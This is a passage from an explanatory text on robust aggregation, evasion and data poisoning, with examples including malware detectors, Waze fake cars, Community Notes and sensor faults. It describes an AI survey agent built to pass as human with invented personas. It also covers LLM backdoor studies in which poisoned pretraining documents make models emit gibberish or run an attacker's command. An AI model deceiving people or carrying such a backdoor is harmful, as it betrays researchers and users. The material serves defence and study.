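An ordinary spam filter adds up evidence for and against a message being spam, so spammers could fool it by adding harmless words. A *monotone* filter prevents this because adding something to an input can never lower its suspicion score. Attackers also disguise malicious Android apps by adding code from harmless ones, which changes the list of features a detector examines, such as the permissions an app requests. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a monotone detector for these apps.

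Suppose a malicious feature scores 5, each harmless one scores −0.5, and the threshold is 2. If a filter sums the scores, an attacker can add seven harmless features to bring the total down to 1.5, and the app gets through. If the filter takes the highest score instead, the result stays at 5 however many harmless features the attacker adds. The MalSets detector takes the highest score on each of 200 learned scales and combines these scores with weights that are never negative.

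Herzog and colleagues trained the detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on later Google Play apps spanning two and a half years. None of five kinds of attack got a detected app past it by adding code. Against detectors without this property, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 96% of the time on average.

The protection lowers detection quality, because harmless features no longer count in an app's favour. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught, was 38.4 out of 100. The same design without the constraint scored 48.1 when nobody was attacking. The guarantee also covers only additions, so it does not protect against an attacker who can remove or disguise the malicious part.

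An operator could apply the constraint only to what the sender controls. Adding text to a bug report would then never make it less suspicious, but a five-year record of valid reports from the same account still could.

### Hiding the verdict

An attacker can adapt only by learning how the filter responds. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek showed how an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple filter to evade it, without knowing the filter beforehand. They tested their methods on spam data.

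This suggests telling senders as little as possible. CrowdStrike, for example, doesn't publish all the features its filter uses. In the Android tests, an attacker who saw only the verdict and added harmless code at random evaded the unconstrained detectors 62% of the time on average. An attacker who also knew the features and saw the score evaded them 90% of the time with one method and 61% with another. Hiding the scores therefore gives limited protection at best. Herzog and colleagues did not test an attacker who never learned the verdict.

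Delaying the verdict on each input slows an attacker who is testing what gets through. An attacker who needs 50 attempts to find a version that passes will finish in under a minute if each verdict takes a second, but will need about seven weeks if each takes a day. With 50 accounts, however, the attacker can try every version on the same day, so delay works best when accounts are expensive. Delay and secrecy also hurt honest senders, who can't correct or appeal a rejection they don't know about.

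### Retraining, and learning from one's own mistakes

Operators can also retrain the filter on the new attacks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, did this with filters that detect intrusions in network traffic. Training a group of models on disguised attacks cut the average share that got through from 41% to 3%. However, the attacks came from a separate model and did not adapt to the retrained filters, so more than 3% would probably get through in practice.

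The Android study is a harder test because the attacker knew the detector fully and disguised every malicious app. Each month, the detector retrained on correct labels for the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence. Evasion of the best unconstrained detector fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and its quality score was 36.7, slightly below MalSets' score. The attacker could still evade one older detector every time, despite retraining. The attacker could also keep adding code to an app until the detector classified it as harmless with such high confidence that no analyst would review it. This tactic lowered the best unconstrained detector's score to 30.3.

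Retraining a filter on its own decisions avoids the human work that correct labels require, but it can train the filter on many wrong labels. On the quiet day in the worked example, the filter labels 2,930 inputs as bogus, and two thirds of them are genuine.

Suppose 3,000 of the genuine inputs come from people who use translation software, and the filter wrongly rejects 1,000 of those and 980 others. None of the bogus inputs is translated. Translated text then makes up 34% of the inputs labelled bogus and 2% of those labelled genuine. A filter retrained on these labels will treat translation as a sign of a bogus input, with a likelihood ratio of about 17, and reject more of these people's inputs. Nothing corrects the mistake, because nobody reads the rejected inputs. This can happen without anyone poisoning the data.

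Dalvi and colleagues saw a different problem when they repeatedly retrained their filter on its own classifications. After spammers added innocent words to their messages, the next filter treated those words as suspicious. The spammers then dropped the words, which became innocent again, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the rejected inputs. A tenth of a quiet day's rejections is 293 inputs. About 198 of those would be genuine, enough to expose the problem with translated text. During the flood, a sample of that size would probably contain at most one genuine input, so the operator should collect these labels on quiet days.

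Human labels can still be one-sided. Some of CrowdStrike's labels came from abuse that its old rules had caught, which favours finding similar abuse. Its staff also staged attacks and investigated cases that no alert had flagged, which helps reduce this bias.

### Online surveys and AI respondents

Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys have long used filters, such as attention checks, against careless answers and simple bots. A typical attention check tells the respondent to pick a particular option. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

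Before each survey, the agent received an invented age, education, income and home state. It remembered its earlier answers and typed letter by letter, making and correcting typos. When a question instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

Some of its answers could still have given it away. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But its score varied with the persona, from 30% for someone who had not finished high school to 95.5% for someone with a postgraduate degree.

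In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's study shows less than its title claims. They distinguish people who use AI to help with answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform without human help. Westwood demonstrated only the second kind. The third kind would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid checks for coordinated activity. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

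*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also funded by Prolific, measures how common AI agents are in real surveys, using 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in twelve of the samples, but about 16% of the 400 responses in the other sample, which came from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, while AI chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon, the lead author, concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

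In its trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With a sample of 124, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 1% would account for every flag outside MTurk, so the true number of agents there could be zero. The true number could also be higher than reported, because the trial covered only five AI systems and did not include Westwood's purpose-built agent. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

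Agents can pass the usual checks, but few seem to have been doing so on most platforms, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. That could change quickly, and Gordon is not confident he can predict the situation even a couple of months ahead.

### Detectors of AI-written text

People who use AI to write their answers are much more common than autonomous agents. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Programs that detect AI-written text seem like an obvious way to filter out these answers.

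In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested text detectors on answers to three real surveys. The detectors readily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than guessing against agents that played a whole person. These agents still behaved differently from people over the course of a survey, and combining several behavioural cues worked better than the best text detector. It raised the chance of ranking a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one by 0.14 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Instructions to the agent could defeat each cue on its own.

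*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. The agents in that study often admitted to being AI and declined to answer, whereas Westwood had instructed his to pass as human. A direct question may therefore stop an ordinary agent but not one built to deceive.

All these methods can wrongly flag honest people. The paste check flags anyone who writes answers in another program and pastes them in. If someone writing in a second language has a model correct the grammar, a detector may be right that the text is partly machine-written, even though the answer is genuine. A rule against AI-written text can also keep out good work, as a ban on AI would have done at curl.

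When few respondents are agents, a larger share of the people a detector flags are innocent. If 1% of respondents are agents and the detector has the same error rates as the filter in the worked example, two out of three people it flags are innocent. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), which examined four sets of survey data, concludes that automated detectors have limits and that researchers still need to inspect responses by hand. A detector's score can help them decide which responses to read first.

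## Combine reports so that false ones cannot move the result

Every filter lets some bogus inputs through. Traffic maps, product ratings and models trained on user data pool many inputs into one estimate, and the pooling method determines how much damage the remaining false inputs can do.

### How many false reports an average can take

If 20 drivers report a speed of 50 km/h and 9 fake drivers report 5, the mean falls to 36 km/h, and the map shows slow traffic on a clear road. The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of false data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. A single false report can do this to the mean if its value is extreme enough.

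Three common alternatives tolerate more:

- The *median* is the middle report after sorting.
- A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the reports at each end and averages the rest.
- *Median-of-means* splits the reports into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

The table shows their results on the example. The trimmed mean drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of reports, with each count rounded down. Median-of-means splits the reports into five groups, with the fakes spread evenly among them.

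| Method | False reports out of 29 that can break it | Estimate with 9 fakes | Estimate with 21 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 36 | 27 |
| Median-of-means | 3 | 35 | 28 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 41 | 27 |
| Median | 15 | 50 | 5 |

With 9 fakes, the median is the 15th of 29 sorted reports, which is honest. With 21 fakes, it is the 21st of 41, which is fake, so the median drops to 5 km/h and is less accurate than the mean.

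Median-of-means does badly here because false reports reach every group. It works better when a large collection contains a few extreme values. With 1,000 reports in 21 groups, ten false reports can spoil at most ten groups, so the median stays within the range of the unspoiled groups' means. The plain median tolerates far more false reports, but when the errors in genuine reports follow a bell curve, it needs about 57% more reports than the mean for the same accuracy.

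### What a minority can still do

Below the breakdown point, false reports can still move the median by a limited amount. Real drivers don't all report 50 km/h. If a share $f$ of the reports is false and all the false ones are low, the median lands on a slower honest driver than before. The share of honest drivers below that one is

$$q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - f}{1 - f} .$$

With 9 fakes among 29 reports, $q$ is about 0.27, and the median is the sixth-slowest of the 20 honest speeds. If those speeds follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median moves by about $0.6\sigma$. The next table gives the shift in km/h for steady traffic ($\sigma = 2$) and stop-and-go traffic ($\sigma = 15$).

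| Share of false reports | Median, steady traffic | Median, stop-and-go | Mean, fakes at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 31% | 1.2 | 9 | 14 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 14.5 | 18 |
| 49% | 4.1 | 31 | 22 |

The median protects well against false reports when honest reports agree. When honest reports vary widely and almost half of all reports are false, the median can do worse than the mean, because nobody can report a speed below zero, which limits how far false reports can lower the mean.

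False reports can move a median without being extreme. In stop-and-go traffic, nine false reports of 40 km/h lower the median as much as nine of 5 km/h, and a filter for implausible speeds would let them through. The worst case is a road where honest drivers fall into two groups. Suppose 11 drivers pass at 90 km/h while 9 wait for an exit at 20 km/h. The median is 90 km/h, but three false reports of 20 km/h lower it to 20.

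All these limits are calculated as if each report came from a different person. An attacker who can create 21 fake drivers for a few cents has a majority, so the breakdown point protects a system only if identities are expensive to create.

### A thousand fake cars on Waze

The navigation app Waze estimates traffic speeds from its users' phones and lets users report accidents and hazards. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested how far fake phones could distort Waze's map. The researchers had approval from their university's ethics board, worked on empty roads in the early morning, and stopped a test if a real user came near, which happened twice.

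With no real users around, one slow fake car was enough to put a traffic jam on the map. The result was the same on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. To find out how Waze combined conflicting speeds, the researchers sent slow and fast fake cars past the same point in varying proportions. This formula fitted the results:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}} \, N_{\text{maj}} + \bar{S} \, N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

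Here $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group, and $\bar{S}$ is the ordinary mean. With the 20 honest drivers in the example, the rule gives 46 km/h for 9 fakes, 39 km/h for 19, and 16 km/h for 21. A minority of fakes distorts this result less than it distorts the mean, but the rule fails abruptly when fakes outnumber honest drivers.

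Creating a fake majority took little computing power. A laptop could run only ten full imitations of a phone, but one server could run 1,000 simplified ones with 2% of its processing power. Wang and colleagues used these to simulate 1,000 cars driving along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. A traffic jam appeared on Waze's map within five minutes and stayed until the end. Fake jams like this can send real drivers on detours, because Waze reroutes them when another road looks faster. The fake jams did not show up on Google Maps, but fake accident reports did.

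The proposed defence makes phones prove they have been near other phones. Waze's server gives one phone a random code to broadcast over WiFi, and a second phone returns the code to show that it is within range. In tests at highway speed, this worked 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Each successful exchange links the two phones. Although fake cars can link to each other freely, they can link to real drivers only through physical phones that the attacker drives around. An algorithm then follows random chains of links from a few trusted points, such as known public WiFi networks. Few of these chains reach the fake cars, so they get low trust scores.

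Wang and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. When all the fakes were connected through one physical phone, a random fake ranked below a random real user more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 phones to make the ranking no better than chance, so each fake car would require about half a phone plus the driving, compared with almost nothing before.

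The encounters came from a mathematical model, so the figures for a real city could differ. Honest people who drive on quiet roads would also have few links and might look fake. In a 2016 update, Waze reduced the location data it collects, which improved privacy, but the researchers still considered fake devices an unsolved problem.

### Reputation weights

A system can also give more weight to people whose past reports were right. Suppose an established driver has a weight of 1 and a new account has 0.1. False reports can control a weighted median once they hold half of the total weight, so outweighing 20 established drivers takes more than 200 new accounts, instead of the 21 needed if all reports had equal weight.

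Weighting reports by their senders' reputations delays an attacker but may not stop one. Fake drivers can build a reputation by repeating the speeds already on the map for a few weeks, then all lie on the same day. The weights also require a way to judge who was right. If senders are judged by whether they agree with the system's own results, enough false reports will change those results and give their senders good reputations.

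### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to prevent a majority of users from deciding the result alone. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta uses a similar method.

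The software models user $u$'s rating of note $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n .$$

The average rating is $\mu$, and $i_u$ measures how generous the user is. The user's viewpoint, $f_u$, is a number the software infers from past ratings, and $f_n$ measures which viewpoint the note appeals to. The remainder, $i_n$, is the note's score, which generally has to exceed 0.40. This is like plotting a note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints and drawing a straight line through them. The slope is $f_n$, and the line's height at the middle of the viewpoint scale determines the score.

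The software penalises large scores more heavily than steep slopes, so it attributes one-sided support mostly to the slope. The following scores come from a simplified calculation that uses published settings and assumes every rater has average generosity and a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5.

| Ratings | Score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0.72 | Yes |
| Only one side rates, and says "helpful" | 0.35 | No |
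| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.29 | No |

In this calculation the number of raters doesn't affect the score, so ten thousand supporters from one side raise it no more than ten do. But if a single account that appears to come from the other side joins 20 of these supporters in rating the note helpful, the score rises from 0.35 to 0.53.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness using X's public data. In their simulation, 100 coordinated accounts rated existing notes so that the accounts appeared to hold a wide range of views. Such accounts can then all support the same note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could cross the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

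They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. This may happen when a rater at the far end of the side that likes the note rates it low, because the line then tilts down at that end and can rise in the middle.

Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and they say X has since deployed countermeasures. Their analysis covers only the core calculation and leaves out other safeguards X already had, such as a search for groups of accounts that rate together. The 10.7% is therefore probably too high for the live system.

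Attackers may also want to hide accurate notes, which is easier because a note needs support from both sides, so either side can block it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated raters and notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, only unhelpful notes appeared.

X has a reputation filter meant to stop bad raters from changing the system's final verdicts. It removes raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings match those verdicts. The filter worked when there were few bad raters, but when they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the verdicts enough to pass the test themselves.

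A group that targeted only notes from one side had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them, and it left other notes unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they rated. These shares are all far below the 50% needed to break a median.

Even without bad raters, the system withheld roughly 40% or more of helpful notes in most of the realistic simulations. It withheld only 1.3% in an ideal case with no polarisation, where everyone rated every note. Truong and colleagues gave each rater a single fixed viewpoint, and real people are more complicated. Both studies measure what coordinated raters could do, not how often anyone tries.

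### Combining updates to a shared model

In *federated learning*, many phones or organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each participant works out how the model's settings should change and sends this *update*, a long list of numbers, to a server. If the server averages the updates, one malicious participant can change the model in any way by sending large enough numbers.

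The *coordinate-wise median* replaces the average with a separate median for each setting. *Krum* chooses one whole update that lies close to many others. If at most $m$ of $n$ participants are malicious, the server does the following:

1. For each update, it finds the $n - m - 2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them.
3. It applies the update with the smallest sum and discards the rest.

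Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2m + 2$, so at most three of ten participants can be malicious. Both methods also assume that honest updates resemble each other, but they may not, because people's data often differ.

Suppose ten people train a keyboard model, and each of them often types a word that none of the others use. For each word, one person sends an update of 1 and nine send 0. Averaging the updates raises every word by 0.1. Taking the median gives 0 for every word, so the model learns none of them even though nobody has attacked it. Krum keeps only one person's update, so the model learns only that person's word.

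Attackers can also hide among the differences between honest participants. If 20% of participants are malicious, they can shift each median by about a third of the honest standard deviation, as in the traffic table. With 1,000 honest participants, that is about eight times the median's random error. The attackers can repeat the shift in the same direction in every round of training, so it builds up like a sensor bias.

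Krum can also select a false update when a model has many settings. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ settings with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then typically $1.41\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart. A false update that differs from the honest average by $0.3\sigma$ in every setting is only about $1.04\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from each honest one. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum selects it. The attacker needs a good estimate of the honest average, which participants with similar data may have.

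### Poison that looks like ordinary data

An operator who holds all the training data can try to find and remove the false points. *Regression*, which fits a line or curve to data to predict a number, is a good test of such defences because the errors are easy to measure. A defence called TRIM repeatedly fits the model to only the points with the smallest errors. SEVER removes points with an unusual influence on the fit, and the Huber method reduces the weight of large errors.

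These defences rely on false points standing out. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) built attacks that do less damage in exchange for staying close to the honest data, and tested them on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences made predictions worse than having no defence. Some defences also failed against attacks that were not designed to be stealthy, once more than about 15% of the points were false.

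False points pull the fitted line towards themselves, which increases the errors of honest points. If there are enough false points, the honest ones have the larger errors, and TRIM removes them instead. In one artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the points were false, even though it had been given the exact number to remove.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which estimates the model's range of uncertainty at each point and rejects data outside it. Contradictory data widen the range, so BayesClean is less likely to reject honest points. It did better than most of the other methods when more than 20–30% of the data was false. The attacks were not designed to get past any particular defence, so BayesClean might do worse against an attacker who had studied it. The researchers also tested a method that checks the data against a small trusted set, which did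 well on three of the four datasets. That method may be the safer choice for an operator who can verify a few hundred records by hand.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Companies train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whatever the size of the model. Larger models are therefore not harder to poison, as they would be if the attacker had to control some share of the text, which was the natural assumption. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

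Researchers tested a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

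The breakdown point is the wrong measure for this kind of attack. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it almost entirely from the poisoned documents, even though they may be a tiny share of all the text. The share should matter more in an attack on a model's general quality, because the clean text counteracts the poisoned text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses the loss of quality on clean text as a function of the poisoned share.

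Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models, though, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

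*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often poisoned comments on public web pages would reach the training data. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting them.

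They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Post-training with clean data removed more of this preference in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and a model about ten times its size kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to operate a computer, with a backdoor that made them run an attacker's command in response to a trigger. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the most effective version survived post-training and worked on 13% of test prompts in the smallest model and 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. A prompt counted as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because the other study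 implanted a general preference rather than a response to a trigger. Ordinary post-training data may correct a preference but contain nothing about the trigger.

In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a type of trigger that was less effective to begin with, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to produce gibberish, but that figure shouldn't be applied to complex behaviours.

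Developers can defend against poisoning before, during or after training, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Removing poisoned documents before training is difficult because a filter has to catch nearly all of them, and the most effective ones in the study by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four methods of exposing backdoors in a trained model. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check a model's actions before they run, because the harmful command has to appear in those actions whatever the trigger was.

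## Detect a sensor that reads wrong

The median of drivers' reports gives the right speed for a road as long as most of the drivers are honest. Many machines have only one or two sensors for each quantity, often of the same make, so they cannot rely on a majority of correct readings. Engineers instead check each sensor by comparing its readings with the values they expect from physics, the sensor's history or other instruments.

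### Five ways to be wrong

Suppose a room's true temperature is 10 degrees, then 15, 20, 25 and 20 again. The table shows what a thermometer would read with each of five common faults.

| Fault | Five readings | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 15, 20, 25, 20 | |
| Constant bias of +3 | 13, 18, 23, 28, 23 | The right shape at the wrong height |
| Drift of +1 per reading | 10, 16, 22, 28, 24 | Equal temperatures give rising readings |
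| Scale error of 20% | 12, 18, 24, 30, 24 | Swings that are too large |
| Frozen after the second reading | 10, 15, 15, 15, 15 | No change and no noise |
| Saturation at 22 | 10, 15, 20, 22, 20 | Peaks cut off at the same value |

A frozen sensor is the easiest to detect, because real readings are noisy. If a working thermometer in a room at a steady temperature repeats its previous value one time in five, the chance of ten identical readings in a row is about one in two million. Saturation is also visible, since readings pile up at the end of the sensor's range. A constant bias can't be detected from the sensor's own data, and a scale error looks like a constant bias when the temperature hardly changes.

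Chughtai (2024), in *Robust Filtering*, separates all of these from *outliers*, which are sudden, sporadic jumps that average out to zero. Outliers often come from communication failures or an ageing sensor. Chughtai's listed causes of bias include poor calibration, clock errors, and a sensor in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. A sensor in perfect working order can therefore still be biased by how it was installed.

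### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The *residual* is the difference between a reading and its predicted value. The prediction often comes from a *Kalman filter*, a program that keeps a running estimate of a quantity and of the estimate's uncertainty. The filter predicts each new reading, computes the residual, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading.

Take a cold store whose predicted temperature is 4.0 degrees. The prediction's error has a variance of 0.09 (a typical error of 0.3 degrees) and the thermometer's noise has a variance of 0.16 (0.4 degrees). The thermometer reads 5.2. The test then has four steps:

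1. Subtract the prediction from the reading. The residual is $5.2 - 4.0 = 1.2$ degrees.
2. Work out how large residuals normally are. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees.
3. Square the residual and divide by that variance, which gives $1.44/0.25 = 5.76$.
4. Compare the result with a threshold. If the sensor is healthy and the errors follow a bell curve, this number has a *chi-squared distribution*, and it exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time.

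The reading passes. A reading of 5.4 would have given 7.84 and raised an alarm. For several sensors at once, the squared residuals combine into

$$d = r^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} r ,$$

where $r$ is the list of residuals and $V$ holds their variances and the correlations between them. The threshold rises with the number of sensors, and for three it is 11.34 at the same 1%.

After accepting the reading, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction $0.09/0.25 = 0.36$ of the residual, to 4.43 degrees. This fraction, the *gain*, is larger when the prediction is more uncertain and smaller when the sensor is noisier.

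A 1% false-positive rate is high for a sensor that reports every minute, since it means about 14 false alarms a day. Engineers often set the limit at three standard deviations instead, which a healthy sensor exceeds once in 370 readings, or about four times a day.

### Small biases add up

A test that checks each reading separately is slow to detect a bias about as large as the noise. If a sensor develops a bias of one standard deviation, a reading exceeds the three-sigma limit only when the noise adds at least two more, which happens 2.3% of the time. The alarm therefore comes after 44 readings on average, and there is a 79% chance that the first ten readings all pass.

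Those ten readings do contain the evidence, because most of them are too high. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, collects it. Let $r$ be the latest residual divided by its standard deviation. After each reading, the test updates a running sum,

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\ S + r - k) ,$$

and raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds $h$. With a healthy sensor, $r$ averages zero, so the sum falls by $k$ per reading on average and keeps returning to zero. With a bias of one standard deviation and $k = 0.5$, it rises by 0.5 per reading on average, and reaches $h = 5$ after about ten. A second sum with the sign of $r$ reversed catches readings that are too low.

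*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control in factories, gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh reading, when the sum is 0.14.

| Reading number | Value | Scaled residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
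| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. None of the 15 readings in the example goes beyond the three-sigma limits of 35 and 65.

The same chapter tabulates how many readings each test takes on average. The row for a quarter of a standard deviation comes from JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, whose figures for a full standard deviation are within 0.1 of the chapter's.

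| Bias, in noise standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | Cumulative sum, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum finds a bias of one standard deviation four times as fast as the three-sigma limit and gives fewer false alarms. These figures are for a pair of sums, one for high readings and one for low. An operator who watches only for high readings would get a false alarm about every 930 readings. The three-sigma limit is slightly faster for large errors, so many factories run both tests.

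Operators can also make a three-sigma chart more sensitive by adding rules, such as an alarm after a long run of readings on one side of the average. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that a set of eight such rules detects a bias of one standard deviation after about 9.7 readings. That is less than one reading sooner than the cumulative sum, and the rules produce a false alarm every 88 readings, five times as often.

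The value of $k$ should be half the bias that the operator wants to catch. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a bias of that size faster on average. The value of $h$ sets the false-alarm rate. At $h = 5$, a company with 1,000 sensors reporting hourly would get about 52 false alarms a day. By a standard approximation, raising $h$ to 8 increases the interval between false alarms from 465 readings to about 9,600, or two or three false alarms a day, while the average delay in detecting a one-sigma bias grows only from 10 readings to 16.

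After a repair, the operator can start both sums at $h/2$ instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This shortens the average detection time for a one-sigma bias from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

All these figures assume that successive residuals are independent. If someone leaves the cold store door open and the model does not account for doors, the residuals stay positive until the door is closed, and the sum rises as it would with a biased sensor.

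### A filter can absorb the fault

The cumulative sum also needs predictions that the faulty sensor has not influenced. A Kalman filter moves its estimate towards each reading it accepts, so a biased sensor gradually pulls the prediction along with it. In the cold store, with a gain of 0.36 and a model that lets the temperature wander, the average residual after a bias $b$ appears is

$$b,\quad 0.64\,b,\quad 0.41\,b,\quad 0.26\,b,\ \ldots$$

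By the sixth reading, only about a tenth of the bias is left in the residual. Over all readings, the bias adds a total of $b/0.36$, or about 2.8 times itself, to the residuals. A bias of one standard deviation would therefore raise the test's sum by at most 2.8 on average, even if the test subtracted no $k$, so the sum would usually not reach 5. The filter's estimate ends up wrong by the whole bias, while the residuals look normal again.

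Drift is even harder to see this way. If the bias grows by $d$ per reading, the average residual settles at $d/0.36$. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations per reading therefore produces an average residual of about 0.03 standard deviations, however far off the sensor eventually gets. To catch such faults, an engineer can compare the sensor's readings with a prediction from other instruments, or with a second filter that leaves this sensor out.

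### Treating the bias as another unknown

The filter can also estimate the bias along with the temperature. Suppose the cold store has a suspect thermometer that reads $x + b + e_1$ and a trustworthy one that reads $x + e_2$. Their difference is $b + e_1 - e_2$, which does not depend on the temperature. With noise of 0.4 degrees in each, one pair of readings gives the bias to within about 0.57 degrees, and averaging 100 pairs gives it to within 0.06 degrees.

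Without the second thermometer, the data contain only $x + b$, the sum of the true temperature and the bias. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high in a store at 4 degrees produces the same readings as an unbiased one in a store at 7 degrees.

Sometimes engineers know the true value and can compare a sensor's readings with it. A gyroscope measures rotation, and a drone on the ground is barely rotating, so the gyroscope's average reading before take-off is almost all bias. In the air, a slow turn and a small bias look the same until another instrument, such as a compass, shows which way the drone is pointing.

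Speed can help too. A cold store can't warm by 3 degrees in one second, so a jump of that size has to come from the sensor. A rise of 3 degrees over several hours could be either. The filter will still divide it between temperature and bias, but the division comes from its settings. If the engineers have assumed that the temperature typically wanders by 0.5 degrees an hour and the bias by 0.1, the filter attributes a share of

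$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.1^2} = 96\%$$

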